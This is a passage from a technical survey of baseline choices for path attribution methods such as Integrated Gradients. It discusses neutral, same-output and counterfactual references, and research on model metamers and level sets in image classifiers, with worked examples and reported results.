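When the baseline is the boundary point nearest the input, the straight path from baseline to input stays on one side of the boundary, because a second crossing would be a boundary point closer to the input. The path may cross the boundary again if the baseline is only the nearest point in a sample.

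Morasso and colleagues also report that this baseline gives only positive scores. A linear example shows why, and shows that the scores exaggerate differences between the weights. Suppose the log-odds are $F = 3x_1 + x_2 - 2$ and the input is $(1, 1)$, where $F = 2$. The nearest boundary point is $(0.4, 0.8)$, because the shortest path to the boundary is parallel to the weight vector. The scores are $3 \times 0.6 = 1.8$ and $1 \times 0.2 = 0.2$. Each score contains the weight twice, once as the slope and once in the difference between input and baseline, so both scores are positive and their ratio is 9 to 1 although the weights are 3 to 1.

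The sign of a score then doesn't show whether high or low values of the feature support the class, because a positive score can appear in either case. Morasso and colleagues want medical users to be able to tell, for instance, whether a larger hippocampus counts towards a healthy diagnosis. They advise users to read the average slopes and the differences separately, which recovers the direction but gives up the single score per feature.

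Their tests used four synthetic data sets with two classes, the largest made of simulated brain images with 5,290 pixels, of which 53 were informative. On the two-feature sets, the boundary points agreed with those from SplineCAM, an exact method for mapping boundaries in two dimensions. This agreement supports the method's search for the boundary but provides little evidence about its explanations of real photographs, where the nearest boundary point may differ imperceptibly from the input.

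Choi and colleagues replace the fixed target with one that comes from the network. In their unlearning-based method, they change a copy of the network slightly so that it gets worse at recognising the input. They then perturb the input until the original network responds to it much as the altered copy responds to the unperturbed input. This way, they don't have to decide in advance which output is neutral. However, the target now depends on how far the unlearning goes, and it need not be neutral in any of the three senses above. If the unlearning step lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.9 to 0.6, a baseline that matches the target perfectly also has a "dog" probability of 0.6, and the scores account only for the drop from 0.9 to 0.6.

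### A reference in the space of predictions

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) specifies both the neutral output and the outputs that the path should pass through before it. The path starts at the input being explained and moves towards an input to which the model assigns equal class probabilities.

They first plan the route in terms of predictions. The square roots of a set of class probabilities are the coordinates of a point on a sphere, because their squares add up to 1. The shortest route between two predictions is an arc on this sphere, known as a Fisher–Rao geodesic. For a prediction of (0.9, 0.1), the arc to (0.5, 0.5) has its midpoint at (0.72, 0.28), whereas ordinary averaging would give (0.7, 0.3). Martino and Tschiatschek divide the arc into equal steps and adjust the image at each one to lower

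$$\mathcal{L}(x) = 1 - \sum_{c=1}^{C} \sqrt{p_c(x)\, q_c}$$

where $q$ is the next set of probabilities on the arc. The loss is zero when the prediction equals $q$. The direction of each adjustment takes into account how strongly the prediction responds to changes in the pixels, and extra terms keep the image and its changes smooth. The number of steps depends on the length of the arc. From a fully confident prediction among 1,000 classes, one of their settings gives 10 steps, in line with the average of 9.7 that they measured on 64 images.

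The images do not always reach the planned predictions. The scores add up to the change in the logit between the input and the image where the path ends, so completeness can hold even if that image is far from neutral. Martino and Tschiatschek report the remaining distance as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the amount by which the entropy falls short of $\ln 1000$. Without a limit on the size of the pixel changes, the divergence averaged 0.148 on ResNet-18 and 2.435 on ResNet-50, equivalent to the uncertainty of an even choice among about 860 and 88 classes, respectively. The limit makes the numerical integration more accurate but tends to leave the final image further from neutral.

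FRInGe does best on Magnitude Aligned Scoring, a version of the insertion and deletion tests that also checks whether the sizes of the scores match the changes in the network's confidence. On the insertion form of this measure, it had the highest average on five of six ImageNet networks when compared with ten earlier methods. On ResNet-18 it scored 0.597, against 0.577 for Blur-IG and 0.443 for IG. On the ordinary insertion test, Blur-IG scored 0.563 and FRInGe 0.492. FRInGe is also slower than IG. It took an average of 55 seconds per image on ResNet-18, where IG with 300 steps took 2.9, and was between 4.7 and 22.3 times slower across the six networks.

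Martino and Tschiatschek's ablation shows that smoothing matters, since the versions without the smoothing terms scored worse on both kinds of insertion and deletion test. But every version followed the same planned predictions, and none combined the same smoothing with a different target, so the ablation does not show whether the neutral target contributed to these gains.

FRInGe-B, a variant that needs less computation, considers only the probability of the explained class and aims for $1/C$. The network can still assign a high probability to another class at the end point. With 1,000 classes and "dog" as the explained class, an image to which the network gives a probability of 0.001 for "dog" and 0.999 for "cat" would meet the target exactly.

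### Averaging over real neutral inputs

All the searches for a single point must choose among infinitely many neutral inputs. Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, a working paper by a single author, avoids the choice by averaging IG over all of them, in proportion to how often they occur in the data:

$$A(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, \mathrm{IG}(X_0, x) \;\big|\; f(X_0) = f_0 \,\big]$$

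Here $f_0$ is the neutral output and $X_0$ is a random baseline with that output. Hentschel defines $f_0$ as the best prediction without any information about the case, which is the mean outcome for regression and the frequency of each class for classification. For classification, the method explains logits after subtracting their average to remove the arbitrary constant. In *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (2026), Hentschel proposes the same kind of reference for Shapley values.

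With continuous outputs, practically no real input has an output of exactly $f_0$. Hentschel therefore gives every training input a weight that falls as its output moves away from $f_0$. Let $r_i = f(x_i) - f_0$ be this gap. The preliminary weights are

$$q_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(r_i/\tau)^2\right)$$

where τ, the bandwidth, controls how quickly the weights fall. The weighted average of the outputs is then close to $f_0$ but rarely equal to it. A small adjustment removes the remaining error:

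$$w_i = q_i \left(1 - \frac{\mu\,(r_i - \mu)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the gaps under the preliminary weights. The adjusted mean gap is $\mu - (\mu/\sigma^2)\,\sigma^2 = 0$. Three inputs with τ = 1 are enough to see the effect:

| Gap from neutral | Preliminary weight | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

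The preliminary mean gap is −0.19, so the adjustment moves weight towards the input above neutral. The mean gap is then $-1 \times 0.26 + 2 \times 0.13 = 0$, and the scores add up to exactly $f(x) - f_0$. If the formula gives an input a negative weight, setting that weight to zero would make the mean gap nonzero again, so Hentschel solves a constrained version of the problem. No valid weights exist if every training output lies on the same side of $f_0$, which indicates a problem with the model or the data.

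Baselines matched to a neutral output depend only on that output, so the same baselines are used for every explanation. The references in local path integration instead change with the model's output for the input being explained.

### A wrong total or a different split

Hentschel illustrates the method with $f = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$, where both features follow a standard normal distribution. The mean of $(x_1 - 1)^2$ is 2 and the mean of $x_2$ is 0, so the neutral output is 2. The average input, $(0, 0)$, has an output of 1, which differs from the mean output because of the squared term.

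The function is a sum of two separate parts, so IG credits each feature with the change in its own part:

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = (x_1 - 1)^2 - (x_1' - 1)^2, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = x_2 - x_2'$$

Averaging over baselines then requires only the averages of $(x_1' - 1)^2$ and $x_2'$. These are 1 and 0 for the mean input, and 2 and 0 for Expected Gradients, which uses the whole data distribution. Among the neutral inputs they are about 1.56 and 0.44. The average $x_2$ is higher among neutral inputs because a typical $x_1$ near 0 contributes only 1 to the output, so the rest must come from $x_2$.

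The table shows the scores averaged over all inputs and the scores for one input, $(-1, 2.2)$, whose output is 6.2. It also includes the neutral point nearest to the average input, which Hentschel suggests using when an auditor needs to see a single baseline. That point is $(-0.37, 0.13)$.

| Reference | Average scores | Scores for (−1, 2.2) | Total for (−1, 2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean input | (1.00, 0.00) | (3.00, 2.20) | 5.2 |
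| Expected Gradients | (0.00, 0.00) | (2.00, 2.20) | 4.2 |
| Nearest neutral point | (0.13, −0.13) | (2.13, 2.07) | 4.2 |
| Canonical Integrated Gradients | (0.44, −0.44) | (2.44, 1.76) | 4.2 |

With the mean input as the baseline, the scores for $(-1, 2.2)$ add up to 5.2 instead of 4.2, the amount by which the prediction exceeds the neutral output. In general, the error in the total equals the neutral output minus the average output of the baselines, so detecting it doesn't require calculating a gradient.

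Expected Gradients explains the right total but divides it among the features differently from Canonical Integrated Gradients. For this input, Expected Gradients ranks $x_2$ first, while Canonical Integrated Gradients ranks $x_1$ first by a wide margin. The two methods would still disagree with more data because their reference populations differ. Hentschel calls the difference a bias, which it is if the quantity to estimate is the average over neutral inputs. Someone who wants to know how a case differs from a randomly chosen one would regard Expected Gradients as correct and Canonical Integrated Gradients as biased. Using the nearest neutral point as the baseline splits the same total a third way.

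Expected Gradients gives average scores of $(0, 0)$ because it compares the population with itself. The average scores $(0.44, -0.44)$ mean that an ordinary input has a larger $(x_1 - 1)^2$ and a smaller $x_2$ than an ordinary neutral input, so they reflect the neutral group as much as the model.

Restricting the references makes sampling more efficient here. The score vector from a single random baseline has a total variance of 7 under Expected Gradients and 1.83 under the neutral distribution, so Expected Gradients needs 3.8 times as many baselines to reach the same precision.

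### Digits and house prices

Hentschel trained a small network on 1,257 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and explained its predictions on another 540. In a second test, Hentschel explained a network's predictions of the logarithm of house prices for 1,465 houses in Ames, Iowa. In both tests, a feature's aggregate importance is its average absolute score over all explained cases. The table compares Canonical Integrated Gradients with Expected Gradients.

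| | Digits | House prices |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of aggregate importance (Pearson) | 0.989 | 0.996 |
| Median cosine similarity of individual explanations | about 0.95 | 0.990 |
| Cases with the same most important feature | about 55% | about 80–83% |

The last figure for houses comes from Hentschel, who reports that the top feature differs in 17 to 20 percent of them. That range also covers the comparison with the mean baseline.

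Either method can be used to find which pixels or house features matter overall. For a single digit, however, the choice of references changes the most important pixel almost half the time. Some of these changes may be trivial, since two strong neighbouring pixels can swap places after a tiny change in their scores. But the top five pixels overlap by about 75 percent on average, which suggests that the disagreement goes somewhat beyond such swaps. Neither data set has a known correct attribution, so these results show that the choice matters but not which choice is better.

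For the digits, a simple baseline, the mean training image, comes just as close to Canonical Integrated Gradients. The two have a correlation of 0.990 in aggregate importance and agree on the top pixel in 59 percent of images. Only the black image has a much lower correlation, at 0.754.

For house prices, the neutral output is 12.014 on the logarithmic scale, or about 165,000 dollars. The references for Expected Gradients have an average output of 12.002, so its total is almost right. The house with average features has an output of 11.948, about 154,500 dollars, which makes the total too large by roughly 7 percent of the price. Canonical Integrated Gradients removes this error and is faster. It explained 1,000 houses in 1.5 seconds with 123 references, while Expected Gradients took 18.7 seconds with 1,000 references. Much of the time saved comes from using fewer references, and the two methods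 would take about equally long with the same number. For the digits, the gain in precision per reference was small, with a median variance ratio of 1.08.

### Neutral on average or one by one

A set of references can have a neutral average without containing a single neutral input. If two references have log-odds of 6 and −6, the network is more than 99 percent sure of opposite classes, yet the average is exactly neutral. Hentschel's definitions distinguish the ideal distribution, which contains only inputs with the output $f_0$, from the adjustment of the weights, which enforces only the average. The difference matters in the quadratic example, where Expected Gradients is neutral on average but its individual outputs have a standard deviation of about 2.6, and it gives a different split.

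The estimate converges to the ideal as the data grow and the bandwidth shrinks, but slowly when there are many classes. For a single output, the best bandwidth is proportional to $n^{-1/5}$, where $n$ is the number of training inputs, so halving it takes 32 times as much data. Ten classes have nine independent logit differences, so the best bandwidth is proportional to $n^{-1/13}$, and halving it takes 8,192 times as much data.

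The digit classifier's low loss limits how many images can have a neutral output. Its average log loss on the test images is 0.062, where log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. When the output is neutral, the network gives the correct digit a probability of about 0.1, which is a loss of 2.3. At most $0.062 / 2.3$, or 2.7 percent, of the test images can therefore be neutral, even if the loss on all the others is zero. At the same rate, the 1,257 training images would include no more than 34 neutral ones, and probably fewer, because networks usually fit their training data better.

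The full set of weights has an effective sample size, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, of about 341, meaning that the weights are as concentrated as equal weights on 341 images. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, any 34 images carry at most $\sqrt{34/341}$, or 32 percent, of the weight. If the estimate of 34 neutral images is about right, at least two thirds of the weight lies on images whose outputs are not neutral. Hentschel also uses a reduced set of 23 images, few enough that the bound allows all of them to be neutral. But a badly written digit is more likely to split a network's output between two classes, such as 4 and 9, than to spread it across all ten, so even these images may be far from neutral.

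The bandwidth rule does not prevent this. Hentschel sets τ to a low percentile of the gaps in the data, such as the fifth. If even the closest images are far from neutral, τ is large and the weights spread over images that the network classifies confidently. The scores for a 3 then mostly compare it with clear examples of other digits. That comparison is reasonable, but it explains why the network predicted 3 over the alternatives, not why its output differs from neutral. It could also explain why the results resemble those of Expected Gradients, whose references are spread roughly evenly over all ten digits.

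The method suits house-price models much better. They have only one output, and many real houses have a predicted price near the average, so each reference can be close to neutral on its own. The same may be true of a loan model with many applicants near the threshold. For a classifier, a user can check whether individual references are near neutral by listing their class probabilities next to their weights. The effective sample size cannot replace this check, because the model's predictions can be just as confident on a small set of references as on a large one.

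## What a comparison between two inputs with the same output explains

Unlike a neutral baseline, a baseline with the same output as the input leaves no difference in output to explain. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites social-science research for the claim that an explanation always answers a question of the form "Why P rather than Q?" That question doesn't apply when P and Q are the same output. The comparison can only explain how two inputs can differ and still get the same output.

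### Two applicants with the same rating

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants by the formula $300 + 4 \times \text{income} - 5 \times \text{debt}$, with both amounts in thousands of dollars. The lender approves anyone with at least 400 points. The model also receives the number of years at the current address but gives it no weight. Ana earns 80,000 dollars, owes 40,000 and has lived at her address for nine years. Ben earns 55,000, owes 20,000 and moved two years ago. Both get 420 points.

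With Ben as the baseline for Ana, IG attributes $4 \times 25 = 100$ to income, $-5 \times 20 = -100$ to debt and 0 to years at the address. Ana's extra income exactly offsets her extra debt, and the seven-year difference has no effect. This helps an auditor who wants to know whether 1,250 dollars of income should make up for 1,000 dollars of debt.

Comparing Ana with Ben does not explain why the lender approved her. If the constant in the formula were 200 instead of 300, both applicants would have 320 points and the lender would reject them, but all three attribution scores would stay the same. Explaining the approval requires a reference with a different rating. The table compares Ben with three altered versions of Ana.

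| Reference for Ana | Income, debt (thousands) | Rating | Score of income | Score of debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 55, 20 | 420, approved | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Ana with slightly more debt | 80, 43 | 405, approved | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Ana with less income | 70, 40 | 380, rejected | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Ana with much more debt | 80, 48 | 380, rejected | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The two rejected versions are counterfactuals. In both comparisons, the attribution scores sum to 40, the difference between Ana's 420 points and the rejected version's 380. All 40 go to income in one comparison and to debt in the other, because each version changes only that feature.

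A same-output comparison can also help to find features that the model doesn't use. The difference floor helps here, because a feature with the same value in both inputs scores zero whether or not the model uses it. But a zero score doesn't prove that a feature is unused, even when its values differ. Suppose the formula also subtracts $0.2 \times (\text{age} - 45)^2$, and Ana is 55 and Ben 35. Both lose 20 points, so age scores zero although it lowers both outputs. The scores also don't always show which differences offset each other. For example, scores of 60, 40, −70 and −30 can be paired in more than one way.

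Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, advise users to choose references that suit their question. One of their models, which predicted whether borrowers would default, gave a high-income applicant a score of 0.28, high enough for rejection. The applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00 when the references were all applications, but 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 when they were only accepted applications. Merrick and Taly prefer the comparison with accepted applications because it leaves out other rejected applications, which they consider irrelevant.

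They found a similar group in a model that predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. About 55 percent of the references had low predictions, like the person being explained, and average attributions between −0.01 and 0.02. Those references also resembled the person in other ways, so there were few differences whose effects had to offset each other. Ben and Ana have the same rating but differ a lot, so comparing them gives large scores.

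### Same decision, different rating

A semi-factual explanation tells a user what could have been different without changing the decision. In an example from *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (Aryal and Keane, 2026), a bank refuses someone a $70,000 loan and explains that it would have refused even a $10,000 one. The applicant learns that the amount was probably not the main problem.

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) notes that semi-factuals have no universally accepted formal definition. According to *NoMatterXAI* (2024), some researchers require the altered input to be closer to the decision boundary, while others accept any input of the same class. Both definitions keep the predicted class the same but allow the output that determines it to change, so a semi-factual is usually not an own-output match. For example, Ana with 43,000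 dollars of debt is a semi-factual because the lender would still approve her, but her rating falls by 15 points and the attributions sum to 15.

Alterfactual explanations come closer to one. Their message is "no matter what" instead of "even if", as in "no matter what your gender is, the decision would not change". Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant Irrelevance*, define an alterfactual as an input $a$ that is as far as possible from the original $x$, subject to

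$$M(a) = M(x) \quad \text{and} \quad d(a, B) = d(x, B)$$

Here $M$ is the predicted class, $B$ is the decision boundary and $d$ is distance. In a linear model, the distance to the boundary is proportional to the gap between the rating and the threshold, so an alterfactual has exactly the same rating as the original. If a network's boundary is curved, two inputs can be equally far from it but have different outputs.

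The aim is to change only irrelevant features, but these conditions do not guarantee that. For example, Ben and Ana are equally far from the boundary but differ in two features that matter. Mertes and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but found in their experiments that an unchanged distance was a good indicator that only irrelevant features had changed. IG could help to distinguish irrelevant features from offsetting ones, because it gives offsetting features non-zero scores.

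Mertes and colleagues trained an image generator to make alterfactuals for a network that distinguishes ankle boots from sneakers. The network gave 96.2 percent of them the same class as the original, even though they looked very different. In a study with 131 people, participants who saw alterfactuals were better at predicting the network's decisions than those who saw no explanation or only counterfactuals. The advantage over counterfactuals was moderate, with a p-value of 0.042, just below the usual threshold. Alterfactuals did not make participants better at recognising which features were irrelevant, although that is their purpose.

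An earlier study by the same group had the opposite result. Participants understood the relevance of features better but did not predict decisions much better. That study used mock-up explanations of a fictional system, the only kind available when *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) introduced the idea. To explain the difference, Mertes and colleagues suggest that people already know a lot about shoes, and even the participants without explanations identified the relevant features well. Together, the studies show that same-class examples can help people, but it is still unclear what people learn from them.

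### Adding a reason to "even if"

A plain semi-factual does not explain why the decision stays the same. Aryal and Keane add a reason. In their example, Mark has a credit score of 550 and gets a $20,000 loan. The bank could tell him that it would have approved even $65,000, because his credit score is good enough.

In their definition, a semi-factual has the same prediction as the original input, differs from it in one key feature (or as few as possible), stays close to it in all other features and is plausible given the data. It is informative only if, on the path from the original to the semi-factual, the key feature's contribution to the prediction falls and the contribution of some other feature, the hidden feature, rises. For Mark, the loan amount is the key feature and the credit score is the hidden one.

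The method finds these features as follows:

1. A genetic algorithm looks for inputs that change the key feature as much as possible and the others as little as possible. It rejects inputs that change the class or have an unusual probability under a model of the data.
2. For each candidate, the method creates ten intermediate inputs on the straight line from the original.
3. At each of these, it calculates every feature's main effect, the part of its SHAP value (an estimate of its Shapley value) that remains after removing its interactions with other features.
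4. It measures whether each main effect tends to rise or fall, using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise.
5. It keeps the candidate whose key feature falls most consistently, and names the feature that rises most consistently as the hidden one.

The method repeats this with each feature as the key feature and returns the best result.

Kendall's tau measures how consistently a contribution rises, not how much. If two main effects both rise at every step, they get the same value even if one grows by a total of 0.001 and the other by 0.5. The search may therefore choose a hidden feature that barely matters, whereas the formal definition uses the total change in the contribution.

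There is also a problem with using main effects. Let $v(S)$ be the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. In a model with just a loan amount and a credit score, the main effect of the credit score is

$$v(\{\text{credit score}\}) - v(\varnothing)$$

Neither term depends on the loan amount, so the main effect of Mark's credit score cannot rise if the score stays at 550 while the loan grows. This measure excludes interactions between two features, however many features the model has, so only interactions among three or more, or small changes in the credit score itself, could make the main effect rise. But the explanation Mark receives, that his credit score makes a larger loan acceptable, describes an interaction between two features.

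Aryal and Keane tested the method on about 38,000 inputs from five data sets. In four of the data sets, almost all of its semi-factuals had a falling key feature and a rising hidden one, as expected, because the method selects for this pattern. They also checked 10,300 of the best semi-factuals from eight existing methods that do not select for it, and 89 percent had the pattern. This is better evidence that the pattern is common, but a model with 20 features has 19 candidates for the hidden feature, so some would rise by chance. Checking randomly chosen pairs of inputs from the same class would measure how often that happens.

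In the first of two user studies, 15 people chose the more useful of two explanations for each of 32 loan decisions. They preferred the one with the added reason 69 percent of the time for approved loans and 80 percent for rejected ones. In the second study, another 15 people saw only plain semi-factuals. They preferred the ones the method rated highly about as often, 69 and 81 percent of the time.

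These studies measured what people found useful, not whether they understood the model better, and the two can differ. In the study by Mertes and colleagues, alterfactuals made people better at predicting the model's decisions but not more satisfied with the explanations.

### Same class, less uncertainty

A reference can also match the input in one output and differ in another. *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (Perez, Skalski and colleagues, 2021) uses such a reference to find which pixels make a classifier uncertain. It explains the entropy of the class probabilities instead of the score for one class, and compares the image with a similar one that the classifier is almost certain about.

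They generate the reference with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, its latent code, and turns such codes back into images. Let $\psi(z)$ be the image that the autoencoder produces from the code $z$, which has $m$ numbers. The search minimises

$$d(\psi(z), x) + \frac{1}{2m}\sum_j z_j^2$$

while requiring the classifier to give the originally predicted class a probability close to 1. The first term keeps the reference similar to the original image $x$, and the second favours codes typical of the training data. Perez and colleagues call the result a counterfactual, but it keeps the predicted class.

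The reference keeps the image's predicted class but not the probability of that class. Suppose a two-class network gives the image probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, with an entropy of 0.67, and gives the reference probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, with an entropy of 0.06. The attributions then sum to about 0.6 and explain why the network is unsure about the image, not why it prefers the first class. A reference with near-zero entropy must have one probability close to 1, so it cannot match the output on an uncertain image. A baseline that matched all the logits would have the same entropy as the image, leaving no difference in uncertainty to explain.

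Perez and colleagues also replace the straight path through pixel space. They run a second search for the code that best reproduces the original image, then move in a straight line between the two codes and decode each point, so the path consists of images that resemble the training data. They correct the remaining reconstruction error with a short straight path through pixel space.

To test the attributions, they blurred pixels in order of their contribution to uncertainty and recorded the largest share of the entropy that this removed. The table gives this share (higher is better) 5 percent of the way through the blurring for small greyscale images and 10 percent of the way through for faces.

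| Method | Digits | Clothing | Smiles | Arched eyebrows | Bags under eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain IG | 0.508 | 0.196 | 0.085 | 0.104 | 0.131 |
| IG, black and white baselines | 0.631 | 0.217 | 0.185 | 0.233 | 0.195 |
| IG, generated reference | 0.872 | 0.431 | 0.215 | 0.244 | 0.179 |
| Generated reference and latent path | 0.866 | 0.386 | 0.389 | 0.278 | 0.233 |

The generated reference accounts for the improvement on digits and clothing, where a straight path does slightly better than the latent one. The latent path matters more on faces. For bags under the eyes, the generated reference with a straight path does worse than the black and white baselines. Perez and colleagues tuned the amount of blur for each task, and a much stronger blur lowered the scores of all the methods.

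### The case for changing the output

Doctors who ask why a network detects a disease in a scan usually want to know what distinguishes that scan from a healthy one. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, therefore use a counterfactual baseline, a generated image of how the same scan might look without the disease.

One example is manometry, which records pressure in the oesophagus during swallowing. Some disorders show up as missing pressure, so the diseased part of the recording has low values. An all-zero baseline hides the disease, just as a black baseline image hides black objects. A healthy version of the recording works better as a baseline because it has normal pressure in that region and so differs clearly from the input there.

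Geiger and colleagues define a perfect counterfactual baseline $x^*$ as one that gives a neutral output and differs from the input only in a minimal set $S$ of features responsible for the prediction. They prove that IG then confines all attribution to $S$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = 0 \ \text{ for } i \notin S, \qquad \sum_{i \in S} \mathrm{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x^*)$$

This follows because features outside $S$ have the same value in both images, so $x_i - x_i^* = 0$ and they score zero. By completeness, the features in $S$ must then account for the whole change in output. A zero difference also causes IG to miss black objects, but it is an advantage here because healthy tissue should receive no attribution for a diagnosis of disease.

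Akhtar and Jalwana's difference floor prevents this result because it requires every pixel to change, including the healthy ones. In a linear model, every healthy pixel with weight $w_i$ would get a score with absolute value at least $\delta |w_i|$.

Real counterfactuals are imperfect, so Geiger and colleagues also limit how far the attributions from any baseline $b$ can be from the ideal ones:

$$\lVert \mathrm{IG}(x; b) - \mathrm{IG}(x; x^*) \rVert_2 \le \left( \tfrac{L}{2} \lVert x - x^* \rVert_2 + G \right) \lVert b - x^* \rVert_2$$

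$L$ limits how quickly the gradient changes, and $G$ limits its size. A baseline closer to the perfect baseline $x^*$ has a lower maximum error, though not necessarily a lower actual error. For example, in a linear model, a baseline that differs from $x^*$ only in pixels with zero weight gives exactly the ideal scores, however far away it is.

The experiments used 80 manometry recordings, 263 chest X-rays with a collapsed lung and 277 brain scans with tumours. Experts had marked the diseased region in each. The table shows the share of attribution outside that region, so lower values are better.

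| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-rays | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Blurred input | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Expected Gradients, training images | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Expected Gradients, healthy images | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Counterfactual from a diffusion model | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Counterfactual from an autoencoder | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

The comparison with healthy training images is the most informative. Like the counterfactuals, these images show no disease, but they come from other patients and also differ from the input in anatomy. The counterfactuals do better on all three data sets, which suggests that keeping the rest of the scan the same matters. They still do not perform well, since at least 60 percent of the attribution falls outside the marked region.

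Geiger and colleagues also added tumour-shaped objects to healthy brain scans and trained a classifier to detect them, so the original scans were perfect counterfactuals. As they moved the baseline from the original scan towards their generated counterfactuals and then towards all zeros, the attributions gradually became less accurate. This supports their theory in a setting where the right baseline is known.

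The overlap with the marked region favours counterfactual baselines to some extent by construction, because the generated images differ from the input mainly in the diseased region and IG can only give scores to pixels that differ. The network's gradients still contribute. When Geiger and colleagues used the difference between the two images as the attribution instead of using IG, the share outside the region rose to between 0.87 and 0.97.

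Attribution with a counterfactual baseline can also miss features the network relies on. Suppose a classifier recognises a collapsed lung partly from a hospital label in the corner of the X-ray, and the generator makes the lung look healthy but leaves the label unchanged. The label then scores zero. The only sign of the problem is that the output on the baseline stays well above neutral, so it helps to check that output before trusting the map.

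The case for a counterfactual is stronger in medicine than in lending. Nothing determines whether a rejected version of Ana should have less income or more debt, but a patient's tissue would look a particular way without the disease, even if a generator can only estimate that appearance.

Geiger and colleagues did not test a baseline with the same output as the input. If the input is a scan with a tumour, such a baseline might be another scan with a tumour. The scores would then reflect how the two scans differ, which would not help a doctor who wants to know why the network detected a tumour. This comparison could help a hospital check whether the network responds to differences between its scanners. If two scans of the same patient from different machines get the same output, large positive and negative scores that cancel would show that the network reacts to differences between the images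 even though its output does not change.

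## Inputs that share an output but not recognisable content

An auditor can read both Ana's and Ben's applications, and a hospital can look at both of its scans, but a baseline built by an optimiser may have no content that a person can recognise. Since 2018, several groups have shown that a network can give the same output for an ordinary photograph and for an image that a person would put in another class or could not classify at all.

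### One image's logits, another image's appearance

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, study inputs that produce the same logits as a given image. They argue that networks are excessively invariant, meaning that these inputs include images whose content differs from the given image in ways that matter for the task.

Jacobsen and colleagues need no optimisation to find inputs that share an output, because they built a classifier that also runs backwards. It turns an image into an equally long list of numbers, from which it can recover the image exactly. Some of these numbers serve as the logits, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combine the logits from one image with the ignored numbers from another, then run the network backwards to produce an image with the first image's logits.

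For an image with two pixels, let the logit be $x_1 + x_2$ and the ignored number $x_1 - x_2$. Image A, $(3, 1)$, has logit 4 and ignored number 2, and image B, $(1, 5)$, has logit 6 and ignored number $-4$. Combining A's logit with B's ignored number gives $(4, -4)$, which corresponds to the image $(0, 4)$. This image has the same logit as A, but each of its pixels differs from A's by 3 and from B's by only 1.

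On ImageNet, the combined images look like B while all 1,000 logits are exactly those of A. The classifier is about as accurate as VGG19 and ResNet18, with an error rate of 29.5 percent compared with their 28.7 and 30.4. Jacobsen and colleagues saw the same failure in ResNet152, an ordinary network that can't run backwards. For that test, they adjusted one image by gradient steps until its logits approximately matched another's. Their main text reports no trial with human participants, so the evidence about appearance is the images themselves.

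### Model metamers

*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) reports tests on people. In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations as a natural input at a chosen stage of a network.

The search starts from white noise and changes it by gradient descent until its activations at the chosen stage match the original's. All later stages then match too, including the final decision. Feather and colleagues accepted the result as a metamer only if the network assigned it the original's class and if, on three measures, its activations were much closer to the original's than those of random pairs of training examples were to each other.

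Two experiments, with 22 and 21 participants, tested metamers made for ten vision networks. Participants sorted the images into 16 categories. Metamers from early stages closely resembled the original photographs. Recognition fell at later stages and was close to chance (6.25 percent) at the last ones, where many of the images look like noise. Results were similar for two speech networks when 20 listeners tried to identify words. Networks trained without labels also produced unrecognisable metamers. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the method to networks that process graphs.

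Other networks also mostly failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet50. Across all the vision networks and stages, recognition by other networks closely tracked recognition by people. Feather and colleagues conclude that many of a network's invariances are specific to that network and not required by the task.

### Level set traversal

A metamer search starts from noise, so it says little about whether the level set also contains clear pictures of something else. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* addresses this with level set traversal, which moves from a source photograph towards a target photograph of another class while the network's confidence in the source class stays high. Each round has four steps:

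1. Take the difference between the target and the current image.
2. Remove the part of it that lies along the gradient, because to a first approximation only that part changes the confidence. Move a fraction of the way along the remainder.
3. Add a small change that raises the confidence, to compensate for curvature.
4. Stop if the confidence has fallen too far below its value on the source.

For example, let $F = x_1 x_2$ and consider a path from $(1, 4)$ towards $(4, 1)$. Both points give an output of 4. The difference between them is $(3, -3)$ and the gradient at the start is $(4, 1)$, so removing the part along the gradient leaves about $(0.88, -3.53)$. Moving by a tenth of this vector gives $(1.09, 3.65)$, where the output is 3.97. The third step corrects the 0.03 drop.

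The experiment used about 1,000 ImageNet photographs as sources, with five targets each. It tested ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a vision transformer, along with an adversarially trained version of each model, which had been trained on deliberately attacked images. In the table, similarity compares the final image with the target, and 1 means identical. The triangle consists of all mixtures of the source and two final images.

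| Network | Similarity to target | Confidence on source | Average on straight path | Average in triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.990 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.915 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S | 0.973 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
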